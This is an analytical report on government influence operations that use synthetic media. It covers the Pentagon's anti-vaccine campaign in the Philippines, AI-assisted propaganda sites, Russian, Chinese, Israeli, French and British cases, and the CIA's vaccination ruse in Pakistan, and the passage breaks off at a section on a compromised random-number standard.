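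At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. "We're stooping lower than the Chinese," one of them later told Reuters. The Pentagon went ahead, running the operation from its psychological operations center in Tampa with General Dynamics Information Technology as the main contractor. A senior officer who took part said, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

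That remark is close to an admission of the incentive problem described earlier. The officials who expected to bear much of the damage were on the video call but had no power to stop the operation. A review of proposed deepfakes could fail in the same way if it only let other agencies comment.

#### How the campaign ended

Facebook warned the Pentagon in summer 2020 that Facebook's staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts. The military replied that many of them served counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It also promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID-19, but the campaign continued into 2021. Facebook executives then complained to President Biden's new National Security Council, which ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging that spring.

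Even this order didn't work at once. Reuters found anti-vaccine posts through April 2021 and other deceptive posts about the pandemic into that summer. *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), a later Reuters story carried by Interaksyon, reports that the Pentagon told the Philippine government its messages about the vaccines and the origin of the virus had stopped in August.

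An internal review uncovered the campaign in late 2021, along with other messaging that a senior defense official called "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The official told Reuters that the Pentagon had since withdrawn parts of Esper's order. Current policy requires commanders to work closely with US diplomats in the target country and restricts messages aimed at whole populations.

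The Pentagon's audit also found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors, and that General Dynamics had not done enough to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

#### What the Pentagon admitted

The Pentagon has admitted more about its anti-Sinovac campaign in the Philippines than about the 2022 network. According to a document reviewed by Reuters, it admitted to Manila that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and effectiveness in messages to Filipinos and had made "some missteps". It also assured Manila that its oversight had improved greatly since 2022. But the Pentagon's Inspector General reported in 2023 that SOCOM's web operations center had no set of standards for such work, which is hard to reconcile with that assurance unless the finding describes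 an earlier period.

But the Pentagon didn't accept Reuters's evidence in full. Its spokesman, Pete Nguyen, said an initial review had found the US military "not responsible" for the troubling posts about the Philippines that Reuters had cited. He declined to say whether contractors or other partners had handled the accounts. The evidence that the campaign existed is about as strong as such evidence gets, but the evidence linking the 300 accounts to the US military is a little weaker. It rests on former officials' descriptions and on X's finding that the accounts belonged to a coordinated campaign, which doesn't identify who ran it.

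#### Whether it cost lives

No one has measured the campaign's effect on vaccination. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail those who refused. The low uptake coincided with the campaign, but a controversial dengue vaccine had made many Filipinos wary of vaccination since 2016, and many already distrusted China. Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts, and Joel Schectman, one of its reporters, told Democracy Now! that the effect was impossible to measure.

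The Senate of the Philippines' *Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2024), a briefing note for a hearing on June 25, raises the same question of whether the propaganda had put people off every brand of COVID-19 vaccine, and also asks what legal remedies the country had. That wider effect is plausible because doubt about one vaccine can spread to others, as happened in Pakistan after the CIA used a fake vaccination program as cover.

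The diplomatic damage is easier to see. The committee's chair, Senator Imee Marcos, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". The operation was meant to weaken China's influence in Manila, but it gave Chinese media a true story to use against the United States. The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* describes the revelations as a propaganda windfall for China, whose state-owned *Global Times* promptly wrote that Washington treated the Philippines as a pawn.

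### News sites with AI-made material

The operations that journalists exposed in 2026 depend less on invented social media users and instead use websites that look like independent news outlets but disclose their US government funding on an "About" page. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) describes two, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, which both began publishing in 2023.

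In January 2026 a man presented the news on Al-Fassel's YouTube channel. Sejin Paik, a deepfake researcher at Georgetown University, thought he was probably AI-made because he almost never blinked. Zuzanna Wojciak of WITNESS reached the same conclusion from his skin, hands and teeth. Both examined the video by eye, and nobody connected with the site has confirmed their judgment. If they are right, the presenter is a deepfake in the broad sense, because he doesn't exist. Another Al-Fassel video, with nearly 1.7 million views, showed an AI-made picture of a futuristic Gaza with captions promising billions in investment.

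The two sites disclose their funding but not who runs them. They share design elements with Central Command's older sites, and Pishtaz News follows only three accounts on X, two of which belong to the command. The command and the Defense Department didn't respond to The Intercept's questions.

DiResta found that Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News belong to a network of at least seven sites. General Dynamics Information Technology is running Google ads for all seven and for an openly military site. She notes that this doesn't prove who commands or edits the sites.

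Advertising seems to have solved the old network's problem of finding an audience. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views. Most were for posts from Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America that has since closed. Its Spanish account had over 56 million views on 227 posts, or about 250,000 per post. Its English account, which posted similar material apparently without promotion, averaged 18 views per post.

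Entorno Diario was also more truthful than its purpose might suggest. DiResta checked 42 of its articles, with help from two language models, and found one major factual error. The slant came from the choice and framing of stories. About 70% of the 553 articles she recovered mentioned China, and none appeared to portray Chinese involvement in the region favorably. One article made a strained connection between a woman's murder in Bogotá and a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital nearby, though both the murder and the delay were real.

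A deepfake detector would be no use against material like this. Some readers sensed that something was wrong and asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether particular posts were true. Grok assessed the claims one at a time, and none of the replies that DiResta read included the fact that the US government was paying for the site. Readers needed to know the article's provenance, meaning who had published it.

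#### La Tilde

La Tilde, a site for Latin America that started development in early 2026, has the most AI-made material of the exposed operations. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) describes how the site mixes personal finance tips with praise for US military operations, including the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Many of its illustrations have file names that contain part of the prompt used to make them, which is better evidence of AI generation than a detector's score. Several files made with the image generator Midjourney also carry the name of Antpack, a Colombian marketing firm.

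The evidence that the text was machine-written is weaker. The Intercept ran articles through Pangram, a text detector, and it flagged several as partly or wholly machine-written, but these detectors also flag human writing. A promotional video shows a newspaper with a garbled headline, a typical sign of AI generation. For its pro-military articles, however, La Tilde used genuine photographs from an official Pentagon library. The AI-made pictures were mostly filler, and the reporting doesn't describe any that depicted a fabricated event.

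An unnamed defense official told The Intercept that Special Operations Command South runs the site. Asked about the command's role, its spokesman repeated the site's funding disclosure, while US Southern Command denied any involvement. The Intercept gives no audience figures, and the site still appeared unfinished in June 2026.

These cases confirm that US-funded influence operations use synthetic media. The public record contains no confirmed US operation that used the kind of deepfake SOCOM's request brings to mind, such as a forged speech, a staged atrocity or an impersonation of a foreign general. Such operations may still have happened, because a well-made fake shown to a small audience is what reporters would be least likely to find.

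### What takedowns leave out

The operations that outsiders know about are probably clumsier than the rest. Facebook spotted the military's accounts easily, and the Pentagon's own audit blamed poor concealment. If a military ran 100 careful operations, each with a 5% chance of exposure, and 20 careless ones, each with a 75% chance, an average of 5 careful and 15 careless operations would come to light. Careless operations would make up three-quarters of the known cases but a sixth of the total.

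Platforms also see only part of an operation. Twitter and Meta gave the researchers only portions of what they had removed, and some of the Central Asian accounts were still active on Telegram and two Russian networks when the 2022 study came out. The 2022 removals also missed the 300 accounts aimed at the Philippines, which stayed on X until Reuters asked about them. A search for fake accounts would find little of the military's other work, which current and former officials told Reuters includes using influencers, front groups and covertly placed ads.

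Engagement measures also don't show whether a post changed anyone's mind. They can miss real influence, since a Filipino mother could have read one post, said nothing and put off her vaccination, and the data would include at most a view. They can also overstate influence. Entorno Diario's 56 million views include people who scrolled past an ad, and some of those who replied were arguing with it.

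Propaganda can also gain influence without a large audience, since a few citations by researchers could matter more to policy than thousands of likes. The Intercept found that a 2024 article in the academic journal *Survival* and a report by Sweden's defense research agency had both cited Al-Fassel.

None of the investigations into these operations measured persuasion, which would require comparing the beliefs of similar people who did and didn't see the material.

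### Do such operations fail and embarrass?

Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, told Biddle that American efforts of this kind "have not worked very well" and can be embarrassing or counterproductive once Americans learn of them. DiResta and Perrino likewise called the benefits of the 2022 network meager and not worth the risk.

The first half of Brooking's judgment is sound for the 2022 network, if success means building an audience, but less certain for the other operations. The vaccine campaign's effect is unknown, and its critics' greatest worry is that it worked. The newer sites paid to reach millions of people. Brooking also told The Intercept in 2026 that quickly made Iranian AI propaganda had captured the internet's attention in a way that the US sites had not, and that AI could let the Pentagon start new outlets and change targets much faster.

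His claim about embarrassment is better supported. The 2022 study led to questions from the White House and intensified a Pentagon review, and the vaccine story led to a foreign senate's inquiry and a private admission of fault. This damage is real even if the operations had some hidden success. But selection may skew the evidence here too, because only operations that are discovered can cause embarrassment.

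Embarrassment also seems unlikely to deter the people who run these operations. The contractor that the audit criticized won a larger contract, and the government continued to fund sham newsrooms. According to Brooking, they survive partly because they are a "rounding error" in the defense budget. They also give a commander who has to show that he is doing something about Iran a network of websites to point to, whether or not anyone reads them.

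Exposure seems to have changed the methods. If DiResta's reading is right, the newer sites use paid ads and slanted but mostly accurate stories, rely much less on fake people to promote them, and carry a disclosure that few readers will find. This is slightly more honest, but Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News displayed no disclosure on Instagram, where many readers would never see the website's "About" page.

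## Other governments that both police and produce synthetic media

Russia, China, Israel, France and Britain also defend against synthetic media, and investigators have linked all five to covert deception online. The evidence ranges from an agency's leaked training slides to an argument about the timing of a single post. Some of the deception involved no AI.

### The fake surrender video of President Zelensky

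On March 2, 2022, a Ukrainian government center warned that the country's enemies might be preparing a deepfake of President Zelensky announcing his surrender, according to WIRED's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). The video appeared two weeks later. *Russian War Report* (2022), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, reports that hackers broke into a broadcast on the channel Ukraine 24 on March 16 and made its news ticker urge Ukrainians, in Zelensky's name, to give up their weapons. The same day, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted a deepfake with a similar message and said that hackers had placed it on Ukrainian websites.

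Zelensky dismissed the messages as a childish provocation in a short video, and Ukrainians made fun of the fake's poor picture and sound. An early warning and a quick denial from a recognizable president worked as a defense without a detector. Some commenters in Russia were not convinced and guessed that Zelensky had posted the first video in desperation and then changed his mind.

The published evidence doesn't identify who made the video, though many accounts, including that of Byman and colleagues, treat it as Russian. NPR (2022) reported on the day that its origin was not yet clear. Its spread on VKontakte doesn't settle the question, because people can share a fake they didn't make. The Telegram channel's copy had a creation time only two hours before the upload. That could mean the channel was close to the forgers, but saving a video again can also reset its creation time. Russia had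 an obvious motive and was the most likely beneficiary, so state involvement is plausible, but it remains an inference.

### Storm-1516

The evidence is much better for Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian network that has been active since at least August 2023. In a 2025 report, Viginum, the French government agency that detects foreign influence online, analyzed 77 of the network's operations. Thirty-five were meant to discredit Ukraine and its leaders, and the other 42 mostly attacked Western politicians or exiled Russian opposition figures.

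The network has used AI-made voices and faces since at least February 2024. In October that year it published a video in which a former pupil, a real person, appeared to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice president, of sexual assault. Several news organizations suggested that the forgers had used the pupil's likeness without his involvement. AI made this kind of fabrication cheaper, but the method already existed, and more than half of the 77 operations relied on hired amateurs who recorded voice-overs or played whistleblowers, often in a strong Eastern European accent.

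In 2025, Viginum confirmed that people and organizations close to the Russian government were involved, but it described coordination by Russian intelligence only as a possibility. Other accounts go further:

- The US Treasury, according to GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network*, said that a Moscow center linked to the military intelligence agency, the GRU, had built a server for generative AI tools.
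- Ukrainian intelligence research, which The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* cites from a Bloomberg investigation, found that GRU Unit 29155 had paid for the servers and AI tools.
- Viginum itself now attributes the campaign to the GRU, according to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026).

These accounts are not fully independent. Viginum's 2025 report relied partly on the US Treasury's statements and on documents that a European intelligence service gave to The Washington Post, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. It is well established that people tied to the Russian state were involved. GRU control is likely, but outsiders can check much less of the evidence for it.

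The campaign is growing, at least by number of views. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, counted 12 aimed at France and Germany in the first half of 2025, with 97 million views, and 18 in the second half, with 147 million views. In August 2026, the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, described deepfakes aimed at Raphaël Glucksmann ahead of the 2027 election.

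Two of the network's false stories exploited the suspicion that Western governments run their own influence operations. One, a video whose voice US intelligence judged to be synthetic, accused the CIA of running a troll farm in Kyiv to defeat Donald Trump. The other claimed that the US State Department was behind Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that imitates news sites.

### ANO Dialog and its detector

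ANO Dialog, a nonprofit that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, is the clearest case of one organization both policing and producing synthetic media. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* announced sanctions on ANO Dialog and its subsidiary, Dialog Regions. It alleges that in 2022 ANO Dialog worked for the Russian government on fake posts that included counterfeit documents, and that in late 2023 its staff identified American, British and other public figures as potential targets for deepfake projects.

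A list of potential targets, like SOCOM's requests, shows only an intention. The Treasury also published its conclusions without the underlying records, and it is part of a government that runs influence operations too. Other governments have reached similar conclusions. The European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023, partly for running War on Fakes, a pro-Kremlin site that poses as a fact-checker. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) states that Russia's Presidential Administration gives ANO Dialog its tasks. But allies share intelligence, so the three governments' conclusions may not be independent.

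Dialog Regions did run a deepfake detector while under US sanctions, as reported. Willkie (2024), a legal digest dated September 9, lists Dialog Regions and its parent as sanctioned. A year later, TASS's *Zephyr system detects deepfake technology in footage featuring Zakharova* reported that Dialog Regions' detector, Zephyr, had flagged a video of the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, still showed Dialog Regions on the US list in early 2026. Dialog Regions' own slides from 2026 present Zephyr as a working system with plans for the year ahead.

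Zephyr appears to be a serious tool. The slides describe five deepfake detection models and one for synthetic voices, with more than 70 rounds of training over two years and a promised checking time of under five minutes per item. Dialog Regions logged 24 deepfakes in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, though part of the increase could come from searching harder.

The organization's head of counter-disinformation claimed accuracy of up to 88% and said that a human analyst makes the final decision, according to Global Digital Forum's *AI-generated content will become indistinguishable to the average user*. Without a false alarm rate or an outside test, nobody can tell how often Zephyr flags genuine videos.

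The bigger problem is that Dialog Regions may not be even-handed. It announced that the Zakharova video was a deepfake after the foreign ministry had already said so. The example in the slides is a fake in which a resident of Kursk criticizes the authorities on state television. Both verdicts may well be right, but both suit the Russian government. Neither the slides nor the TASS story mentions a verdict on a fake that helped Russia, although Storm-1516 has produced many such fakes.

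Dialog Regions, TASS and a third organization also founded the Global Fact-Checking Network in 2025. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined several of its articles and found consistent problems with sources and methods. One article claimed that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees, citing a European survey whose actual figure was much higher. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes Russia as using fact-checking both as a shield at home and as a weapon abroad. A working detector could make such a network more persuasive, because correct verdicts on some fakes would lend credibility to false articles on other subjects.

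Not all of Russia's defensive work is propaganda. In early 2024, the government was drafting deepfake rules after a rise in scams in which criminals pose as the victim's boss, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Targets Deepfakes Amid Surge in Phone Scams* (2024). An interagency group on unlawful deepfakes was still meeting in May 2026, when Tatyana Deshkina of the Russian company VisionLabs presented her firm's detection work in *Практический опыт VisionLabs в области выявления дипфейков* (2026). A government can protect its own citizens from deepfake fraud while deceiving foreigners.

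### China's labeling rules and the GoLaxy papers

China has the strictest labeling rules of the five countries. Since September 1, 2025, its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required AI services to attach two labels. One is visible or audible, such as text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the company that provided the service. Platforms must check for the hidden label. If it is missing but they find other traces of AI, they must mark the post as suspected synthetic content. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

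These rules could help ordinary users a great deal. They also help the authorities trace a file to the service that produced it, which is useful against both fraud and dissent. But the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and in practice they do not reach a contractor who uses private software to post on X for readers in Taiwan. They are therefore not evidence that the Chinese state avoids unlabeled fakes abroad.

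Private companies do much of both the policing and the production. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a system in which for-profit firms are built into censorship, surveillance and propaganda. A company that learns to find unwanted posts for a censor acquires much of the data and software it would need to spread propaganda.

GoLaxy is the best-known example. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010 (Defense One, 2025). Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal papers and later released them in *The GoLaxy Documents* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security). GoLaxy publicly offers to collect data and analyze opinion for Chinese companies and the government. According to The New York Times, the company claims in the internal papers that its "Smart Propaganda System"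 can reshape public opinion on the government's behalf and aim messages at individual internet users.

The papers are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weaker evidence of what it did, because a company looking for customers has reason to exaggerate. Brett Benson, one of the two Vanderbilt researchers who made the papers public, told The Record he was very skeptical at first. The researchers say the papers indicate campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, as well as work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. The papers also included photographs of Americans, which could be part of an operation, a plan or a sales pitch. Defense One found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company.

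Other cases of Chinese use of synthetic video are better documented. In early 2023, Graphika found that Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network, had distributed clips from an invented news outlet, Wolf News, with AI-made presenters. Later that year, Meta linked the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta had used almost the same wording about the US military. It did not name the office in charge in either case, and the wording deserves the same weight in both.

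A pro-China message alone is much weaker evidence of government involvement. *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a pro-China account on X shared a fake image of a downed American refueling aircraft during the US conflict with Iran in early 2026. Anyone could run such an account, including a private citizen who believed the image was real.

### Israel and the Evin Prison video

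On June 23, 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners. While the strikes were reportedly still under way, an account on X posted an AI-made video of an explosion at the prison's entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott et al., 2025), written mainly by researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced the account to a network of more than 50 fake profiles. The network, which the researchers named PRISONBREAK, urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

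The profiles all dated from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain. They posted mostly from desktop computers, during office hours in the Middle East. These patterns are strong evidence that a professional team ran the profiles.

Half an hour after posting the video, the network began telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, assuring them that the area was safe. Most of these posts had almost no views, but one had 46,000. Anyone who followed it would have walked toward a site that Israeli aircraft had bombed within the previous hour or so.

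Other fakes endangered people who had no say in them. In August 2025, the network shared an AI-made video of three well-known Iranian singers performing a protest song with new lyrics calling for revolution. All three live in Iran and had been imprisoned for supporting the 2022–23 protests, and one had received a death sentence that a court later overturned. The video had only 466 views when Fittarelli and colleagues wrote about it, but a single view by Iran's security services would be enough to put the singers at risk.

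#### How confident the researchers were

Fittarelli and colleagues wrote that they "cannot conclusively attribute" the network. They compared three explanations and gave each a likelihood:

- **High:** an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one.
- **Medium-high:** an agency of the US government.
- **Low:** some other government.

These ratings describe how well each explanation fits ten pieces of evidence. All ten fit Israel. For the United States, three fit, six could go either way, and one doesn't fit. Five count against any other government. The ratings can't be read as probabilities, because the first two explanations can't both be much more likely than not if they are alternatives.

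Some of the ten overlap. For example, the researchers list advance knowledge of the strikes separately from the match between the posts and the strikes, although the first is largely inferred from the second. The first strike came at 11:17 and the video appeared at 12:05, 48 minutes later. The researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have made the video in that time without advance warning, but consider it less likely. Video generators have become faster since, so a similar gap would be weaker evidence of advance knowledge today.

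Israel's foreign minister reposted the video about an hour after it appeared and never retracted it. That is consistent with Israeli involvement, but he may have been fooled, as the news outlets were. Taken together, the evidence makes Israel the most likely sponsor, though it is weaker than in cases where a platform used login records to identify the operators.

Israel also has a civilian agency, the National Cyber Directorate, that warns companies and the public about impersonation with AI. Nobody has reported a link between that agency and PRISONBREAK.

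### France and Britain

Viginum, a French government agency, makes the country's defense unusually easy to inspect. Its report on Storm-1516 lists all 77 operations, names the websites involved and states how confident the agency is in many of its judgments, so outsiders can check much of its work. The government set up Viginum in 2021 within the defense secretariat, part of the prime minister's office. The agency has detected more than 150 foreign operations since March 2025, according to The Economist.

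Exposing a fake quickly can help. In February 2026, Storm-1516 put the name and photograph of Victor Cousin, a reporter for Le Parisien, on a fake story linking President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. The story drew more than a million views before the site went down later that day. Viginum quickly publicized the forgery, and Cousin said news coverage therefore focused on the detection rather than the false claim.

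France's documented deception predates Viginum. In December 2020, Meta removed 84 Facebook accounts, 14 Instagram accounts and several pages and groups that targeted mainly the Central African Republic and Mali, and linked them to individuals associated with the French military. It removed rival Russian networks at the same time. The French and Russian accounts had argued in public and accused each other of being fake.

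The case shows covert deception by people tied to the French military, but not a deepfake program. It also can't show whether Viginum would expose such a network, because the agency didn't exist yet. Viginum's mandate covers foreign interference, which would exclude a French operation in Mali, so the agency can report accurately on Russian operations without protecting anyone from French ones.

In 2014, NBC News and The Intercept published British government documents from Edward Snowden about the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group, a unit of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The unit's training slides listed ways to discredit a target, such as changing the person's photographs on social networks or writing a blog in the name of a supposed victim. The slides are very strong evidence of who planned the deception, but they don't prove that anyone used these tactics. The documents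 are also far too old to show how GCHQ uses generative AI.

Ten years later, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, ran a Deepfake Detection Challenge with partners including the Alan Turing Institute, inviting companies and researchers to present tools. GCHQ answers to a different minister, the foreign secretary, but the Home Office has also used hidden messaging. In 2016, The Guardian reported that a Home Office communications unit had used a private firm to produce counter-extremism material for British Muslims without disclosing the government's role. The work involved no deepfakes, and some of the material may have been accurate.

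Britain also publicly accuses others. Its 2026 paper on Russian information warfare announced sanctions on 56 people and organizations. In a note at the end, the UK government says that part of the analysis comes from open sources and that other information might contradict it, a warning few governments attach to an accusation.

### The cases side by side

| Government | Defense | Documented deception | Role of AI | Who was behind it |
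|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Zephyr detector, work on deepfake rules | Zelensky surrender video | Central | Russian state plausible, unproven |
| Russia | As above | Storm-1516 | One method among several | State-linked people well established, GRU control likely |
| China | Mandatory labels | Spamouflage | AI-made news presenters | Linked by Meta to people in law enforcement |
| China | As above | GoLaxy's claimed campaigns | Claimed in company papers | Ties to the state well supported, direct control unconfirmed |
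| Israel | Cyber directorate's warnings | PRISONBREAK | Central to its best-known fake | Israel most likely, not conclusive |
| France | Viginum | Fake accounts in Africa | Not central to the case | Linked by Meta to people in the military |
| Britain | Detection challenge | GCHQ deception tactics | None, too early | GCHQ, from its own documents |

The table can't show which government deceives most, because Western researchers look harder for Russian operations than for British ones, and American platforms supply much of the data. Fittarelli and colleagues also complain that platforms now restrict access to the account data that would settle who was responsible for an operation.

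### Whether institutions make a visible difference

Separating detection from deception makes some difference. A French analyst who studies Russian fakes doesn't work for the people who ran accounts in Mali, whereas Dialog Regions belongs to an organization that several governments accuse of making fakes. Viginum also publishes enough for outsiders to find its mistakes, while Zephyr's developers publish little more than a headline accuracy figure. But no government's detection agency in these cases, in a democracy or an autocracy, exposed a fake from its own side, which is the result that would matter most.

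Viginum may at least be willing to annoy friendly governments. The Economist lists Israel among the countries that target France, along with Iran and pro-Chinese actors. Accusing a partner is easier than accusing one's own army, but Dialog Regions has not publicly accused even a partner.

A free press has a clearer effect. The Guardian, a British newspaper, exposed the Home Office's hidden messaging. In 2024, the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter and the newspaper Haaretz exposed fake accounts aimed at American lawmakers. The New York Times later reported that an Israeli ministry had commissioned the campaign, though the ministry denied doing so. When Citizen Lab published its findings on PRISONBREAK, Israelis could read about them in Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution*. Russian journalists also investigate their government's operations, but often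 from exile. For example, the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group based in London, published the leaked records that SGDSN cites on payments to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel.

The press still depends on outsiders for much of its evidence about these operations. An American company found the French network, Canadian and American researchers found PRISONBREAK, and an American contractor leaked the GCHQ slides. A journalist in Paris or London can publish such findings safely, but usually has no more access to login records than a journalist in Moscow.

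Exposure also affects the people responsible less than the contrast between political systems might suggest. In December 2025, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who runs fake news sites from Moscow. Russia gave him a medal the same month, The Ukrainian Week reports. Russia rewarded deception openly, but a democracy can also keep paying people whose deception it has officially regretted, as the United States did with the contractor behind its vaccine campaign.

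Courts have done the least, and none exposed or stopped any of the operations in the table. Governments use the law against foreign operators, as when the FBI seized web domains linked to Doppelgänger in 2024, but a person deceived by a covert account rarely learns who ran it and so has nobody to sue. A Malian who argued on Facebook in 2020 with a fake account posing as a neighbor would have had to discover its link to France, prove harm and find a court willing to hear a case about a foreign military's secret work.

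## Cases in which a protective program lost trust

The people behind a covert operation seldom suffer much when it is exposed, so most of the harm, if there is any, falls on others. The size of that harm to deepfake defense is unknown, because no one has documented a case in which people stopped believing a government's detectors after its military made deepfakes. The closest comparisons are other protective programs that lost trust or political support after someone exposed, or merely alleged, a link to spying or deception.

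### The CIA's vaccination drive in Pakistan

In 2010, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and it wanted proof before launching a raid inside a partner country. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the city. The agency planned to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston.

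Afridi hired junior health workers who knew nothing about the espionage, and he did not tell the Pakistani health authorities. The team started in a poor neighborhood in March 2011 and then moved to the suburb where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on July 11.

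Islamist groups in Pakistan had long claimed that vaccines were a foreign plot to sterilize Muslims. The Pakistani Taliban could now point to a vaccination drive that really had been a foreign plot, though not one to sterilize Muslims. In June 2012 they issued a religious edict warning that polio workers might be spies, citing Afridi as the example.

#### How the researchers measured the damage

Vaccination rates change for many reasons, so comparing only the years before and after the disclosure would prove little. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, also compared districts. They expected the news and the propaganda to have more effect where more people had voted for a coalition of Islamist parties in 2008, because many of its voters sympathized with the Taliban.

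Suppose, for illustration, that vaccination falls from 50% to 48% in a district with little Islamist support and from 45% to 37% in one with a lot. Whatever affected both districts equally accounts for 2 points of the fall, and the method attributes the other 6 points to the disclosure and what followed it. The full calculation estimates a number β in an equation of this form:

vaccinated = β × (born after disclosure × Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + other controls

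The district effect controls for lasting differences between places, such as geography, and the birth-month effect controls for changes that affected the whole country. A negative β means that vaccination fell more where Islamist support was higher.

The data came from a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Interviewers checked each child's vaccination card, and the researchers did not count vaccinations that parents only remembered. Most Pakistani children who get the polio vaccine receive their first dose within three months of birth, so the researchers treated children born after July 2011 as fully exposed to the news and left out those born in the few months before that.

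The table gives the results for first doses. The fall is for each standard deviation of extra Islamist support. A standard deviation measures how much districts typically differ from the average.

| Vaccine | Average share vaccinated | Fall | Fall relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |
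| All three | 24.9% | 5.7 points | 23% |

Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile. Afridi's team had given a different vaccine, so the distrust had spread from one drive to vaccination in general.

Polio cases also seem to have increased. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more cases per district, nearly doubling the average of 0.9. This result is weaker than the one on vaccination because it uses only four years of annual counts and treats all of 2011 as coming after the disclosure, which happened in July.

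#### The checks on other causes

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no faster decline in vaccination in Islamist districts among children born before the disclosure. If there had been one, the method would have wrongly attributed an older trend to the CIA.

The result also does not appear to be explained by health workers no longer visiting those districts. Government records showed no difference in the number or scope of vaccination drives, and adding the records to the calculation barely changed the result. Militants began a campaign of murdering health workers in July 2012, but the study period was ending by then, and the sample did not include the worst-affected region. Adding data on armed conflict also made little difference to the result.

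Two other patterns suggest that parents had changed their minds. First-dose rates for polio and for the combined vaccine fell about 3 points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumor about sterilization and is hard to explain by a shortage of vaccinators. Parents in Islamist districts became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to consult spiritualists, homeopaths and other informal healers.

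The study can't cleanly separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Vaccination fell more where people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources, although mainstream media had covered the ruse well. That suggests the propaganda caused much of the decline, but the data on news habits come from a 2013 survey, after the events. The study also compares districts with each other, so it would miss any loss of trust that was equal everywhere. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination looked much the same before and after.

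Trust partly recovered. The gap was smaller for children born after mid-2012, around the time vaccinators began carrying religious books and phone videos that endorsed vaccines. In January 2013, the deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programs as cover again.

#### What carries over to deepfakes

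The CIA used the protective program as its cover. A detection agency would do the equivalent if it knowingly called a genuine video fake, or if it hid spyware in a detector it gave to foreign journalists. The connection is less direct when an influence unit makes deepfakes while DARPA funds detectors elsewhere, so 23–39% is probably too high an estimate of the loss in this more usual case. The figure also compares the most receptive districts with the least receptive ones, so it doesn't measure the loss across a whole country.

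Deepfake defense is also more fragile because a vaccine protects a child even if the parents distrust the people who gave it, while a finding that a video is fake helps only people who believe it. An adversary is also ready to exploit a real government deception, as the Taliban did. The Russian network Storm-1516 has already spread false stories about American influence operations, and a true story would be more useful to it.

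### A random-number standard with a possible back door

Cryptography is a closer parallel, because the US government has a double role there too. NIST publishes standards for protecting data, and it has taken advice on them from the National Security Agency (NSA), which also breaks codes.

Encryption software relies on a random-number generator to produce secret numbers that outsiders cannot guess. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that an attacker who can predict those numbers can decrypt messages and forge authenticated ones. In principle, such an attacker could also forge the signature on a provenance record.

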